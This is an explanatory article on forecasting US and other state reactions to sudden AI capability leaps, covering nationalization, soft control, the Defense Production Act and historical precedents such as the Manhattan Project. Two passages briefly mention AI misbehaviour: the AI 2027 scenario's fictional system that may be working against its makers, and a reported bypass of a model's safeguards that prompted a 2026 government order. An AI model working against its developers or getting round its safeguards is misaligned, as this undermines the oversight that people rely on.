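# Forecasting how states will react to a sudden leap in AI capability

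## What is being forecast and how past cases are used

Researchers, professional forecasters and users of prediction markets try to predict what governments will do when AI systems become much more capable within a short time. Their forecasts are mostly about the United States, where the leading developers are. Many of the forecasts start with a count of what governments did after earlier technological shocks and emergencies.

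On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been public for three days, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

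Bloomberg, in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), called the order unprecedented. Whether a forecaster could have predicted it from history depends on which past events they counted as similar. They would presumably have found no earlier orders cutting off a commercial AI model already in public use, but if they had asked how often the US government keeps foreigners away from privately developed technology on security grounds, they would have found many cases, including strong encryption. Neither search would have told them when the order would come.

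### From the capability to the government's belief

A sudden leap is a large rise in what AI systems can do that arrives over weeks or months, faster than governments had planned for. The definition refers to planning because a government can expect roughly the right kind of shock and still have no plan that fits it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recounts that pandemic influenza topped the British government's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading a disease, as they did with COVID-19.

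Before a government can respond to a leap in AI capability, the capability has to appear, and the government has to learn of it and believe that it matters. A forecast can go wrong at any of these three steps, and a forecaster who thinks only about how bold governments are, or how captured by industry, will tend to skip all of them.

The most careful forecasting exercise on the subject assumes that the leap in capability happens. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, a study for the think tank IAPS, Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025) asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy to suppose that a US developer reaches a threshold called AIR-10 by the end of 2035. AIR-10 is an AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. In principle, one could test for it by giving some research teams ten weeks without recent AI and others one week with the new system,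 then having judges compare the results without knowing which teams had used it.

A system like that would first show its strength inside the company that built it, which makes it hard for a government to learn of it. Two participants thought the government was more likely to step in after seeing impressive results than during training, when it might not realise what a training run was about to produce. Another disagreed, saying officials probably follow progress inside the companies closely enough to avoid such a surprise. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US government's ability to detect and respond to AI threats, describes how a government can prepare for this problem, for instance by finding out where the major data centres are and securing the power to shut one down quickly.

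One workshop participant expected the government to overlook AIR-10 even if it knew about it, because a faster research process is not very striking. The participant thought the government would wait for a later, more visible milestone. Four others thought the capability might come within a few years, too soon for a slow-moving government to have a plan in place.

A hypothetical example shows how much the middle steps can lower a forecast. Suppose the capability has a 50% chance of appearing before some date. If it appears, the government has an 80% chance of learning of it in time; if the government learns of it, a 60% chance of taking it seriously; and if it takes it seriously, a 50% chance of acting. The chance that all of this happens is 12%. A forecaster who assumes the government will learn of the capability and take it seriously gets 25%, more than double, even with the same estimate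 of how likely the government is to act after that.

The multiplication leaves out the chance that governments act on early or mistaken beliefs. The United States began its atomic bomb project years before anyone had a bomb. In June 2026 the alarm concerned a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that other public models could already do what the demonstration showed. Whoever was right, the government's belief was enough to produce the order. So the chance of a reaction to a false alarm has to be added to the 12%.

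### What a government might do

Nationalization, the transfer of a private firm or project to government ownership or direct government operation, is the reaction people argue about most. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) describes a related but weaker process, in which a government gains more and more control over private AI companies through contracts, rules, equity stakes and pressure, without taking full ownership. The paper lists thirteen sets of levers. Those at the mild end include reporting requirements and one-off contracts, while one near the other end makes a government agency the only lawful distributor of the most advanced models.

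Emergency regulation means binding rules that a government makes quickly after a shock, often under powers that let it skip normal procedure. The best-known such power in the United States is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private production for national defence.

A government can use a secrecy order to forbid the publication or sharing of knowledge that private people have produced. Export controls also restrict sharing, but less completely, by requiring a licence to pass goods or knowledge to foreigners. They apply within the United States too, because US law treats giving controlled knowledge to a foreign national there as a "deemed export". An export rule could therefore shut out Anthropic's own foreign employees.

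A crash programme is a state project given exceptional money and priority to reach a capability quickly. A state can start one without taking over a private company, though people often confuse crash programmes with nationalization because the Manhattan Project comes to mind for both. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) distinguishes three routes to a US national project: nationalizing the developers, building an independent government project, or forming a partnership with industry.

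Another possible response is inaction, meaning that no binding measure takes effect in time to affect the outcome. Hearings and voluntary pledges count as inaction, and so does a strict law that takes effect after the outcome is settled.

These reactions overlap. The June order was a binding rule made in haste that kept knowledge from foreigners and tightened the state's control over a private company, so a person scoring old predictions could count it as emergency regulation, secrecy or soft nationalization. Reactions can also follow one another. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) predicts that the US government will first demand information, then set conditions on release, then draw the companies into defence work. It treats an outright takeover as a serious option only if all those steps fail or a crisis comes.

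The categories also don't apply equally well to every country. The same essay argues that China's government already has so many ways to direct its AI companies, including party channels, data rules and the allocation of computing power, that it has less need to seize one. A prediction that China will nationalize its AI industry could therefore be false even if the Chinese state has more control over its AI industry than the American state has over its own.

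A usable forecast therefore specifies the state, the act and the deadline. "Governments will step in" specifies none of these, so almost any outcome would confirm it. Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked how likely it was that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first AIR-10, given that a US developer succeeded by 31 December 2035. They counted a project as government-led only if the government both decides when training starts and stops and obtains the finished model. A project would not qualify if the president could halt a company's training run but the government never received the model. Their definition of nationalization is also narrower than the ordinary one, because the work must begin in one private laboratory and finish in one government laboratory. If the government took over a company before the decisive training run began, the result would count as the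 work of a government laboratory instead, and a forecast of nationalization would be scored as wrong even though the takeover had happened.

The wording of a question can change a forecast substantially. On Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money, traders on the question *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* at one point put the chance of "hard" nationalization of at least one frontier developer (a company building the most capable models of its time) by 1 January 2030 at 47%, and the chance of "soft" nationalization at 78%. Hard nationalization required majority ownership or something close to total control. A company would count as softly nationalized if, for example, it had permanent government liaisons with broad oversight inside it and had to follow federal cybersecurity rules stricter than the industry's usual ones. Neither figure is worth much as a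 probability, because trading was thin and the money was not real, but the 31-point gap between them comes from the definition alone, since the companies and the date are the same.

The deadline can matter as much. The US government lifted the June order after eighteen days, so "Will the government restrict a commercial AI model in June 2026?" and "Will such a restriction be in force on 1 August?" have opposite answers.

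### Counting past cases

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which a given outcome occurred. The cases the forecaster judges comparable are called the reference class. Suppose a forecaster collects twelve past leaps in technologies with military uses, and the government took over the leading firm or project in three of them. The base rate of takeover is then 25%.

A colleague might object that only leaps during a war or a tense rivalry resemble the present. Four of the twelve cases qualify, and a government took over the technology in two of them, so the rate becomes 50%. A third person, who thinks AI is mostly a commercial technology, might add eighteen civilian inventions to the original twelve cases. Governments took over none of the eighteen, so the rate falls to 3 in 30, or 10%. All three people have counted correctly, but they disagree about which past cases resemble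 AI, and counting more cases won't settle that.

Having only twelve cases makes the problem worse. If the scorer changes one doubtful case from "no takeover" to "takeover", the rate rises from 25% to 33%. Even if the cases were independent draws from a single process, three takeovers in twelve would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 57% (the 95% confidence interval). They are not independent, because governments remember what they did last time and copy each other.

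A forecaster who finds no takeover in twelve past cases should not conclude that takeover is impossible. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary case in which the event happened and one in which it did not, so s occurrences in n cases give an estimate of (s + 1)/(n + 2). For none in twelve, that is 1/14, or about 7%. The rule is crude, but it prevents an estimate of zero for an event that has no precedent.

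The way cases are selected may also bias the forecast. Dramatic interventions leave archives, memoirs and famous names, while an invention that a government noticed and left alone leaves very little. A list drawn from memory will therefore probably contain too few cases of inaction, making the rate of every other reaction too high. The cases also need to match the outcome being forecast. Anderson-Samways and Delaney counted who had built 35 American technologies, which is relevant to whether the state will lead an AI project but is not direct evidence of how the state reacts when a private company develops the technology first.

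Forecasting from the record of similar cases is called the outside view. The inside view is reasoning from the details of the case at hand, such as who is president, what the law allows, how much the companies are worth, and whether their staff would stay on under government orders. Cheng and Katzke take the inside view when they argue that full nationalization is unlikely because the parent companies of several AI laboratories are worth more than a trillion dollars each. A single comparison, such as one with the Manhattan Project, is not really an outside view either, because one chosen case can't show how often an outcome occurs.

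Most forecasters use both, starting with the base rate and then adjusting it. Suppose the AI company in the 25% example holds classified defence contracts. The forecaster checks the twelve past cases and finds such contracts in two of the three takeovers and three of the nine other cases. They were therefore twice as common where a takeover followed (67% against 33%). As odds, 25% is 1 to 3. Using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, the forecaster multiplies these odds by two to get 2 to 3, or 40%. Counting directly gives the same answer, since the government took over two of the five firms with contracts.

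Most of the company's value may lie in a few hundred researchers who could resign, which one participant in the IAPS workshop raised as an obstacle to nationalization. If none of the twelve firms was like that, the forecaster cannot get a multiplier from the record and has to guess one. If the guess is that the risk of resignations halves the odds, they return to 1 to 3 and the forecast returns to 25%, though half of the reasoning behind it is now the forecaster's judgement.

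A forecaster can also give some past cases more weight than others, instead of multiplying odds. *Will the US Government Control the First AGI?*, a study written on the Pivotal research fellowship, used this approach for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Because advanced AI is expensive to build, the author counted each very costly past project three times, which raised the rate of US government control from 28% to 31%. The author described the weight of three as only a reasonable guess, and thought the plain base rate was not very useful by itself because it leaves out everything particular to AI and to the present government.

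Either method can lead a forecaster to count the same fact twice, for example by restricting the reference class to military technologies and then raising the estimate because AI matters to the military.

### Six views of what states will do

Forecasters and historians of technology have drawn quite different expectations from the past:

- The state will take over the leading AI projects once it grasps their military importance.
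- The state will gain control step by step, through contracts, rules and shares, and will never need to own the companies.
- A shock, most likely one with visible victims or a frightening near miss, will bring emergency rules within weeks or months.
- States will turn to secrecy and restrict who may publish, share or use the most advanced work, as they did with nuclear physics.
- States will do little, or will act after the period in which acting could have helped.
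- What one state does will depend mostly on its rivals, who will race to catch up, sabotage the leader or bargain for limits.

Several of these six views can be true at once, for different states or at different times. Their supporters disagree about which past cases count, and the atomic bomb, the computer, a pandemic and a terrorist attack give very different base rates. They also disagree about whether government reactions to AI since 2023 fit the pattern they expect. If past cases turn out to be poor predictors of government action, that would weaken all six views, including the one with the most historical support.

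## The view that the state will take over the leading AI projects

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of this view in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He presented this as a forecast rather than a wish, writing that he would almost never recommend heavy government involvement in an industry and was not confident that a government project would be competent. But he could not imagine Washington letting a San Francisco startup develop superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people.

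Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the existing American arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s, so he thinks officials will treat it like nuclear weapons rather than the internet. He thinks a private company cannot keep its models from Chinese intelligence without vetting, surveillance and guarded data centres that only a state can provide. Its chief executive would also hold a kind of military power that democracies don't leave to private citizens. And at some point, with AI systems improving week by week, someone would have to decide whether ambiguous safety evidence justifies delaying a training run while a rival catches up. He compares that period to fighting a war and thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow.

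Most of this explains why a government ought to take charge. It supports a prediction only if officials recognize the same facts in time, and Aschenbrenner argues that they will by analogy with early 2020. In late February of that year, hardly anyone in power took COVID-19 seriously. Within a few weeks, the US had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He expects a similar reaction around 2026 or 2027, prompted by a frightening demonstration, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure on its own, or by the discovery of Chinese spies inside the AI companies. The analogy supports his prediction of a fast response more than his prediction of a takeover, because in 2020 the US government bought its vaccines from private companies and took over none of them.

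The prediction is also vague about ownership. Aschenbrenner says the project need not look like literal nationalization. He expects the leading companies to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the cloud providers and the government, and to deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, so he could be right even if the state never owned a share. But anyone could check some of the details at the end of 2028: whether the leading companies have merged, whether Congress has appropriated trillions of dollars for chips and power, and whether a few hundred researchers have moved to a secure site. Forecasters are far more sceptical about nationalization in the narrow sense, and participants in the IAPS workshop put its probability at about 4%.

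The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, describes how a state might come close to controlling an AI company through contracts. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows the government a model that is almost as good at hacking as the best humans. Someone suggests nationalizing the company, but cabinet officials think that is premature. Advisers from the tech industry warn the president that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". The president settles for adding security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract. Chinese spies then steal the model, and the White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team. By May the contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on the models.

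In October a whistleblower leaks evidence that OpenBrain's newest system may be working against its makers. The government expands the contract again, creating a committee of officials and company leaders to manage the company jointly. It considers replacing the chief executive but gives up after intense staff protests. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes a passage from one of the scenario's two endings, in which the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the five trailing American projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

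In the AI 2027 scenario, the government moves from its first briefing to joint management in eight months, without buying or seizing the company. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more readable, says in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) that he and his colleagues don't predict full nationalization. He expects the state to treat AI companies like uranium miners, as private businesses that it watches closely because of what others could make with their product.

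The AI Futures Project has also run a four-hour game based on the scenario more than thirty times. Players have included AI company researchers and congressional staff. On its *About Us* page, the group says that major intervention is unlikely before someone builds an AI system that can do a research engineer's job, and that governments will consider extreme moves after that. In some games, the players representing governments did very little and the leading company ended up with the power. The games show that informed people find both intervention and inaction believable, but not how often real governments would choose either.

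### People who want a takeover

Schneier and Sanders (2026) call for public ownership but do not predict it. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, they argue that the government should step in if the two companies fail financially. They would turn the research side into something like the national laboratories and run the data centres like water or electricity utilities, and they point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs. A sudden leap in capability would presumably raise the companies' value, at least at first, and make such a failure less likely.

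In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman goes further and argues that the state should seize the companies and pay their owners nothing. He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in private hands, and control of it as a matter of sovereignty. His reasoning is close to Aschenbrenner's about the chain of command, though their politics are very different. Some defence hawks also support a national project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to secure such a project, cites a US commission on economic and security relations with China that formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

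People can expect the state to take over the leading AI projects without wanting it to. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats a US national project as one of four main paths for AI development, but Barnett and Scher oppose it because they think it would probably bring an arms race and a high risk of losing control of the AI. For a forecast, the number of people calling for nationalization matters little compared with whether any of them can bring it about. The Cairo Review mentions one small sign of movement toward nationalization, a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence. It interprets the phrase as early contingency planning.

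### The atomic bomb

People who hold this view most often cite the American atomic bomb, but the government was slower to act on it than the comparison usually suggests. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938. In March 1939 George Pegram, a physicist at Columbia University, telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for its representatives to meet Enrico Fermi, who was trying to start a chain reaction in uranium. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the Navy expressed interest and asked to be kept informed, but nothing else came of the meeting.

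In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with help from the physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs might be possible and that Germany was probably working on them. Roosevelt heard the message only on 11 October, as Gosling (2010) recounts in *The Manhattan Project*, a history for the US Department of Energy. He set up a small committee on uranium, which first met ten days later and soon asked for four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. The first government money, $6,000, came in February 1940. Private foundations paid for most of the research in 1939 and 1940.

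In mid-1941 the official advice was still discouraging. The National Academy of Sciences thought in a May review that a bomb was impossible before 1945, and in a second review in July it could promise no immediate applications. A few days later Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's new office for scientific research, received a draft report from Britain's MAUD Committee. The committee had calculated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most easily, would produce an enormous explosion. It thought that existing aircraft could carry the bomb and that it could be ready in about two years.

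Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941 and got permission to find out what a bomb would cost, but not to start building one. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, and Roosevelt approved the next stage six weeks later. In the summer of 1942 the Army took over engineering, purchasing and the choice of sites. It created the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August and put Leslie Groves, the officer who had overseen construction of the Pentagon, in charge of the project on 17 September. In December Roosevelt approved full-scale plants.

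The Army therefore took control about three years after Einstein's warning, a little over a year after the MAUD report, and eight or nine months after Pearl Harbor. To apply this case to AI, a forecaster has to decide which of these events a sudden leap resembles. If it resembles Einstein's letter, which described a possibility that few people could judge, the precedent suggests years of small committees and small grants. A convincing public demonstration might be more like the MAUD report, but the Americans who acted on that report were also about to enter a world war. Gosling concludes that no single decision created the project and that the government committed itself gradually. Aschenbrenner accepts much of this and expects the government to be late and clumsy again.

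The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946. In its most expensive year it took 0.4% of GDP and 1% of federal spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The same share of an economy of about $30 trillion would be $120 billion a year, so the trillions that Aschenbrenner expects Congress to provide would be a much larger commitment. Bush's first estimate for the expanded project was $400 million. Secrecy helped the budget grow to five times that, because only a few members of Congress knew what they were paying for, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*. A government could hardly hide trillions in spending on chips and power stations, and Aschenbrenner thinks Congress would have to take part.

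The Army also had no company to seize, because nobody was selling products based on fission in 1942. The state took charge of university research it was already funding and hired private firms, including the chemical company DuPont, to build and run the plants. The bomb is therefore a strong precedent for a crash programme but a weaker one for nationalizing a business with customers and shareholders. Aschenbrenner mentions another wartime project, the B-29 bomber, which cost more than the atomic bomb. Boeing built it under contract and remained a private company.

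### Railroads, telephones and steel

The First World War provides better examples of the US government taking over working businesses. Congress had passed a law in August 1916 that let the president take control of transport systems in wartime. By December 1917, eight months after the country entered the war, loaded freight cars were clogging the lines to the eastern ports, and the competing railroads had failed to clear them. President Wilson took control of the railroads on 28 December, and his Treasury Secretary, William McAdoo, ran them as one system. In March 1918 Congress guaranteed the owners an annual payment based on their average operating income over three earlier years. The government returned the railroads to their owners on 1 March 1920.

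The government then took over the telephone and telegraph companies in the summer of 1918. Telegraph operators were threatening to strike, and in July Congress passed a resolution allowing the president to take over the wires for the rest of the war. Wilson did so at the end of the month and gave control of them to the Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, who had long wanted public ownership of the wires. The government returned them to the companies a year later. Burleson's role is a reason not to dismiss today's advocates of public ownership completely, since an emergency can give someone who already wants a takeover the chance to carry one out.

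In both takeovers, the US government acted during a war under a law Congress had passed, paid the owners, and later returned the industry to private hands. They show that the government can take over a whole industry within days once it has the legal power. They are weaker evidence about sudden leaps, because railroads and telegraphs were old technologies by 1917. The government acted because a service the war effort needed was breaking down or about to stop. Radio is a closer match, since it was still young when the Navy took over the country's commercial stations in April 1917, but there too the government acted because war had been declared, not because the technology had advanced.

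President Truman tried to do something similar without a law. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War and a few hours before a strike, he ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills. His lawyers argued that the president's general powers as head of the executive and commander in chief were enough. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that such an order needed a basis in either an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that this one had neither. When Congress passed a major labour law in 1947, it had considered and rejected seizure as a way of dealing with strikes. In a separate opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when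 Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants.

The Supreme Court's decision against the steel seizure makes a sudden seizure of an AI company by presidential order less likely to survive in court, though it would not stop Congress from authorizing one. A president might also try an indirect route. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the government could get a result similar to nationalization by monopolizing the computing power needed for frontier training, but notes that experts disagree about whether this is feasible without approval from Congress or the courts. A court might also rule too late to undo a seizure. The Court took eight weeks to rule on the steel seizure, and the owners got back the same mills they had lost, but officials who seized an AI company could copy its models on the first day.

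### Banks, oil and the value of the prize

Nationalizations of banks and oil companies provide a much larger sample than one country's wartime takeovers, with cases from all over the world. *Systemic Banking Crises Revisited* (Laeven and Valencia, 2018) counted 151 systemic banking crises between 1970 and 2017, and governments nationalized important banks in many of them. Rich countries with strong traditions of private property did so too. Sweden took over two large banks in the early 1990s. In 2008, Iceland took over its three biggest banks, and Britain bought a majority of the Royal Bank of Scotland and did not sell its last shares until 2025.

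The share of these crises that involved nationalization would overstate how readily governments take over failing banks. Laeven and Valencia count a banking crisis as systemic only if there were serious signs of distress and the government intervened heavily. Intervention usually counts as heavy if the government used at least three of six kinds of measure, one of which is significant nationalization. A crisis in which the government nationalized banks is therefore more likely to enter the database than an equally bad one in which it didn't.

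Bank nationalizations also follow failure. Governments step in because a bank's collapse would hurt its depositors and cause other banks to fail. This record is therefore most relevant to Schneier and Sanders's proposal, and to a leading AI company that could no longer pay for the data centres it ordered. It is much weaker evidence of what a government does when a company suddenly becomes more capable.

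Oil is a better guide here because its value can rise sharply while the company that produces it stays the same. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011), Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin studied nationalizations around the world from 1960 to 2006. They found that governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and when political institutions placed few checks on the people in power. The pattern held when they compared each country with itself over time, so it does not simply reflect some countries being more inclined to nationalize than others. In their model, state ownership is less efficient than private ownership, but governments still nationalize when the price is high enough.

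Simple arithmetic shows why a jump in value can tip the decision. Let V be what a company is worth under private ownership, and t the share of that value the state already gets through taxes. If the state seizes the company, a fraction e of the value survives under its management, and the seizure has a fixed cost C in lawsuits, retaliation and frightened investors. The state comes out ahead financially if

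eV − C > tV, or equivalently (e − t)V > C.

Suppose a state can collect 25% of an AI company's value in taxes, or seize the company, which would preserve 65% of its value but carry a fixed cost of $80 billion. Seizing a company worth $100 billion would lose the state $15 billion, while taxing it would bring in $25 billion. If a leap in capability raises the company's value to $500 billion, taxes would bring in $125 billion and seizure $245 billion. Seizure becomes more profitable because the fixed cost is now smaller relative to the company's value, even though the government is no greedier and no better at running companies. In this example, seizure brings in more than taxes once the company is worth more than $200 billion.

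The US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, so the cost of seizing a company would rise with its value and most of the financial gain would disappear. High valuations can therefore be an obstacle to nationalization in the United States, as Cheng and Katzke argue, even though high oil prices made it more common elsewhere. The compensation requirement also means that Ackerman's proposal to pay nothing would face a serious legal fight. The oil findings are therefore a better guide to states whose leaders face few legal limits than to the United States.

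An American government would more likely take over an AI company for security than for money. It may mainly want to keep a dangerous capability away from others, in which case it matters less how much of the company's value survives the takeover. Even a badly run state laboratory would serve that purpose, as long as no rival was close behind.

### Whether a state could run what it took

Hallard (2026), in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, argues that an AI company, unlike an oil field, does not keep most of its value when its old owners leave. Hallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier developer for several years, describes the company's most important knowledge as tacit, meaning that the people who have it cannot fully write it down. Nobody has a reliable recipe for a leading model, and it can take a long investigation to find out why a training run disappointed. Meta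 hired star researchers from its rivals with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars, but it had still not caught up with the leaders when Hallard was writing in early 2026.

The most important researchers can also leave easily. California law lets them move to a competitor at will, and many are rich enough not to need the salary. Hallard imagines the government forcing a company to remove a model's refusals to do certain military work. The staff stop working late, and the job takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior people resign within a month, their teams have to reorganize, and investors start to worry about political risk. The company can no longer raise enough money for the computing power it has promised to buy. The government guarantees its debts in return for board seats, but the new paperwork and security clearances slow the research further, leaving the state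 in control of a company that has fallen behind.

Hallard invented the details of this thought experiment. In the arithmetic above, it bears on e, the share of the value that survives a seizure. If e is lower than the share that taxes already bring in, the state loses money by seizing the company, however valuable the company becomes. The Cairo Review describes the same difficulty in China, where a company could lose its best researchers and make slower progress after a takeover.

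The Army's lack of expertise delayed the Manhattan Project somewhat but did not stop it, because the Army kept the scientists and hired companies that knew how to build chemical plants. The first officer in charge, Colonel James Marshall, knew nothing of nuclear physics and put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted at once. His replacement, Groves, secured it within two days of taking command. But the scientists had a strong reason to stay. Several of the most important were refugees from fascism who feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. A government that took over an AI company in peacetime, against the wishes of its staff, could not count on the same loyalty. Senior employees have left an AI company over a disagreement before, when they quit OpenAI over safety and founded Anthropic.

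A more serious reply is that AI may replace many of the people whose departure would do the damage. Every frontier developer is trying to automate its own research, and Hallard accepts that this could defeat the argument. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, but if automation left it depending on fifteen executives who oversee the research, it would be much more like an ordinary defence contractor, and the government knows how to deal with executives. The government can also wait until the staff have lost their bargaining power. Hallard calls this "nationalization by patience" and considers it perhaps the most likely outcome in the long run.

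This reply is strongest after a sudden leap in AI capability. An AI system that speeds up research tenfold, the AIR-10 threshold, would probably do much of the work that now makes researchers hard to replace, so evidence about how badly companies cope with resignations today may not apply. It is uncertain how much bargaining power staff would lose. In *AI 2027*, the loss of staff who fail the security checks is only "somewhat costly" by May because AI systems already do so much of the work, yet in October protests by the remaining staff still save the chief executive. Hallard thinks the last fifty people in the building might keep their bargaining power indefinitely.

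Automation would not calm investors or foreign customers. The economist Tyler Cowen stressed both groups in Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium* (2026), just after the June order against Anthropic's models. He asserted, without explaining why, that the US government could not nationalize the AI companies and then run them effectively. He also argued that Washington needs the companies to stay in business and wants their stock market listings to go well, that many of their best people are foreigners, and that they have to sell abroad while staying ahead of China. From these limits he guessed that Washington would take some precautions and then let the models return. The government did lift the order, which supports his reasoning, though lifting a restriction is much easier than giving up a company.

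A government could limit investors' losses by guaranteeing their income, as Congress did for the railroads in 1918. Officials might also accept the losses if they believed the country's survival was at stake. But Hallard argues that the damage can begin before the government has taken anything, because investors in every AI company would react to the first credible threat. An administration that wanted a takeover would have to act before markets fell, or make its case while share prices and retirement savings were already dropping.

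Allies could make a takeover easier or harder. Aschenbrenner hopes for a coalition of democracies modelled on the secret wartime agreement in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea would contribute their part of the chip supply chain. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which Washington shows its allies only outdated models, and European leaders demand a pause when they find out.

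## The view that the state will gain control step by step without ownership

A government can control much of what a company does without owning any of it. Cheng and Katzke expect the United States to treat its AI companies this way, and in 2024 they called predictions of a new Manhattan Project unrealistic. By then the AI industry had more than a trillion dollars of private funding, tens of thousands of workers and customers throughout the economy. The big technology companies had tied their AI laboratories closely to the rest of their business, so a government could not easily take over the laboratories without damaging the rest.

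Cheng and Katzke also doubt that officials would want a takeover. American policymakers mostly believe that private competition gave the country its lead in AI, and a takeover would end that competition. The government mainly wants to use the best models for defence, keep them from China and prevent disasters. It can pursue each aim with a contract or a rule, which would cost far less than buying a company. Cheng and Katzke therefore expect officials to add measures one by one as their worries grow, and to nationalize companies fully only as a last resort.

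This forecast depends largely on how worried the government is. Lawsuits and trillion-dollar valuations would deter officials from taking ownership if they regarded AI as one important industry among several, but officials who thought superintelligence was months away might find the money and change the law. The forecast also assumes that control has time to grow gradually. If officials take two to five years to become as worried as AI researchers are, they will probably try many small measures along the way. A sudden leap could shorten that period to weeks, leaving officials with only the powers they already had.

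Those powers are considerable, and a government may only need to mention them. Two officials could visit each leading company, politely ask to follow its progress, and say they hope the arrangement never has to become official. US laws on exporting militarily useful technology are broad enough that many companies would agree rather than risk a court case. Nobody would publish such an arrangement, so a forecaster who counts only laws and orders would miss it.

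### How the levers work

The government's simplest means of control is its spending. As a customer it can set terms and drop a supplier that refuses them, but AI companies don't depend much on its business. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) put the company's value at $380 billion. The government has much more influence if it can also tell its other contractors to stop dealing with an AI company, because they include the cloud providers that AI companies rent their computers from.

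Contracts can also carry security requirements. A company that does classified work needs clearances for its buildings and staff, which gives the government a say in whom the company employs. But Anthropic got its facility clearance only after eighteen months of vetting. Because clearances are slow, a government responding to a sudden leap would have to speed up the vetting or restrict the work to people it had already cleared.

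Pre-release access lets officials test a model before the public gets it. In April 2026 Anthropic briefed several agencies on its Mythos model before making it available outside the company. Such access gives a government knowledge it badly needs after a leap, but gives it control only if the company has to wait for approval. Export licences give it more control. The order of June 2026 took two models away from American users as well as foreign ones because of the rule on deemed exports.

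Such measures could add up to control. If the government required its approval for every large training run, clearances for everyone involved, and a copy of the finished model, it would decide when training starts and stops, and it would obtain the result. The IAPS study used these two conditions to define a government-led project. The shareholders would still own the company and collect its profits.

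### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act contains two powers that could greatly affect an AI company. The priority power lets the government place an order that a supplier must accept and fill before its other orders, which might give the military first access to a company's models. The allocation power lets the president direct materials, services and facilities to particular uses, which might include moving computing power from one developer to another.

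The Act also lets the government demand information from companies. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) describes how the Biden administration used this power to make AI developers report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order behind that requirement in January 2025, so the government has already given up one of its means of control.

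The COVID-19 pandemic shows what the Defense Production Act can do in an emergency. On 27 March 2020, President Trump told his health secretary to use it to make General Motors produce ventilators. The company was already preparing to build them with Ventec, a small manufacturer. Twelve days later, the health department announced a $489 million contract for 30,000 ventilators, and the partners finished delivering them around the start of September.

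The administration also used the Act against 3M, which makes respirator masks, and asked it to stop sending American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America. The company objected publicly. Within days they agreed that 3M would import 166.5 million respirators from its foreign factories over three months and continue exporting. Later the government used priority orders to get vaccine makers their supplies first.

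Cecire (2025), in *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, calls the law one of the government's most significant tools for mobilizing the civilian economy, and in 2020 it helped officials act within weeks. But General Motors and 3M were willing to sell to the government, even if they disagreed with it about price, speed or other customers, and they already made the products or were about to.

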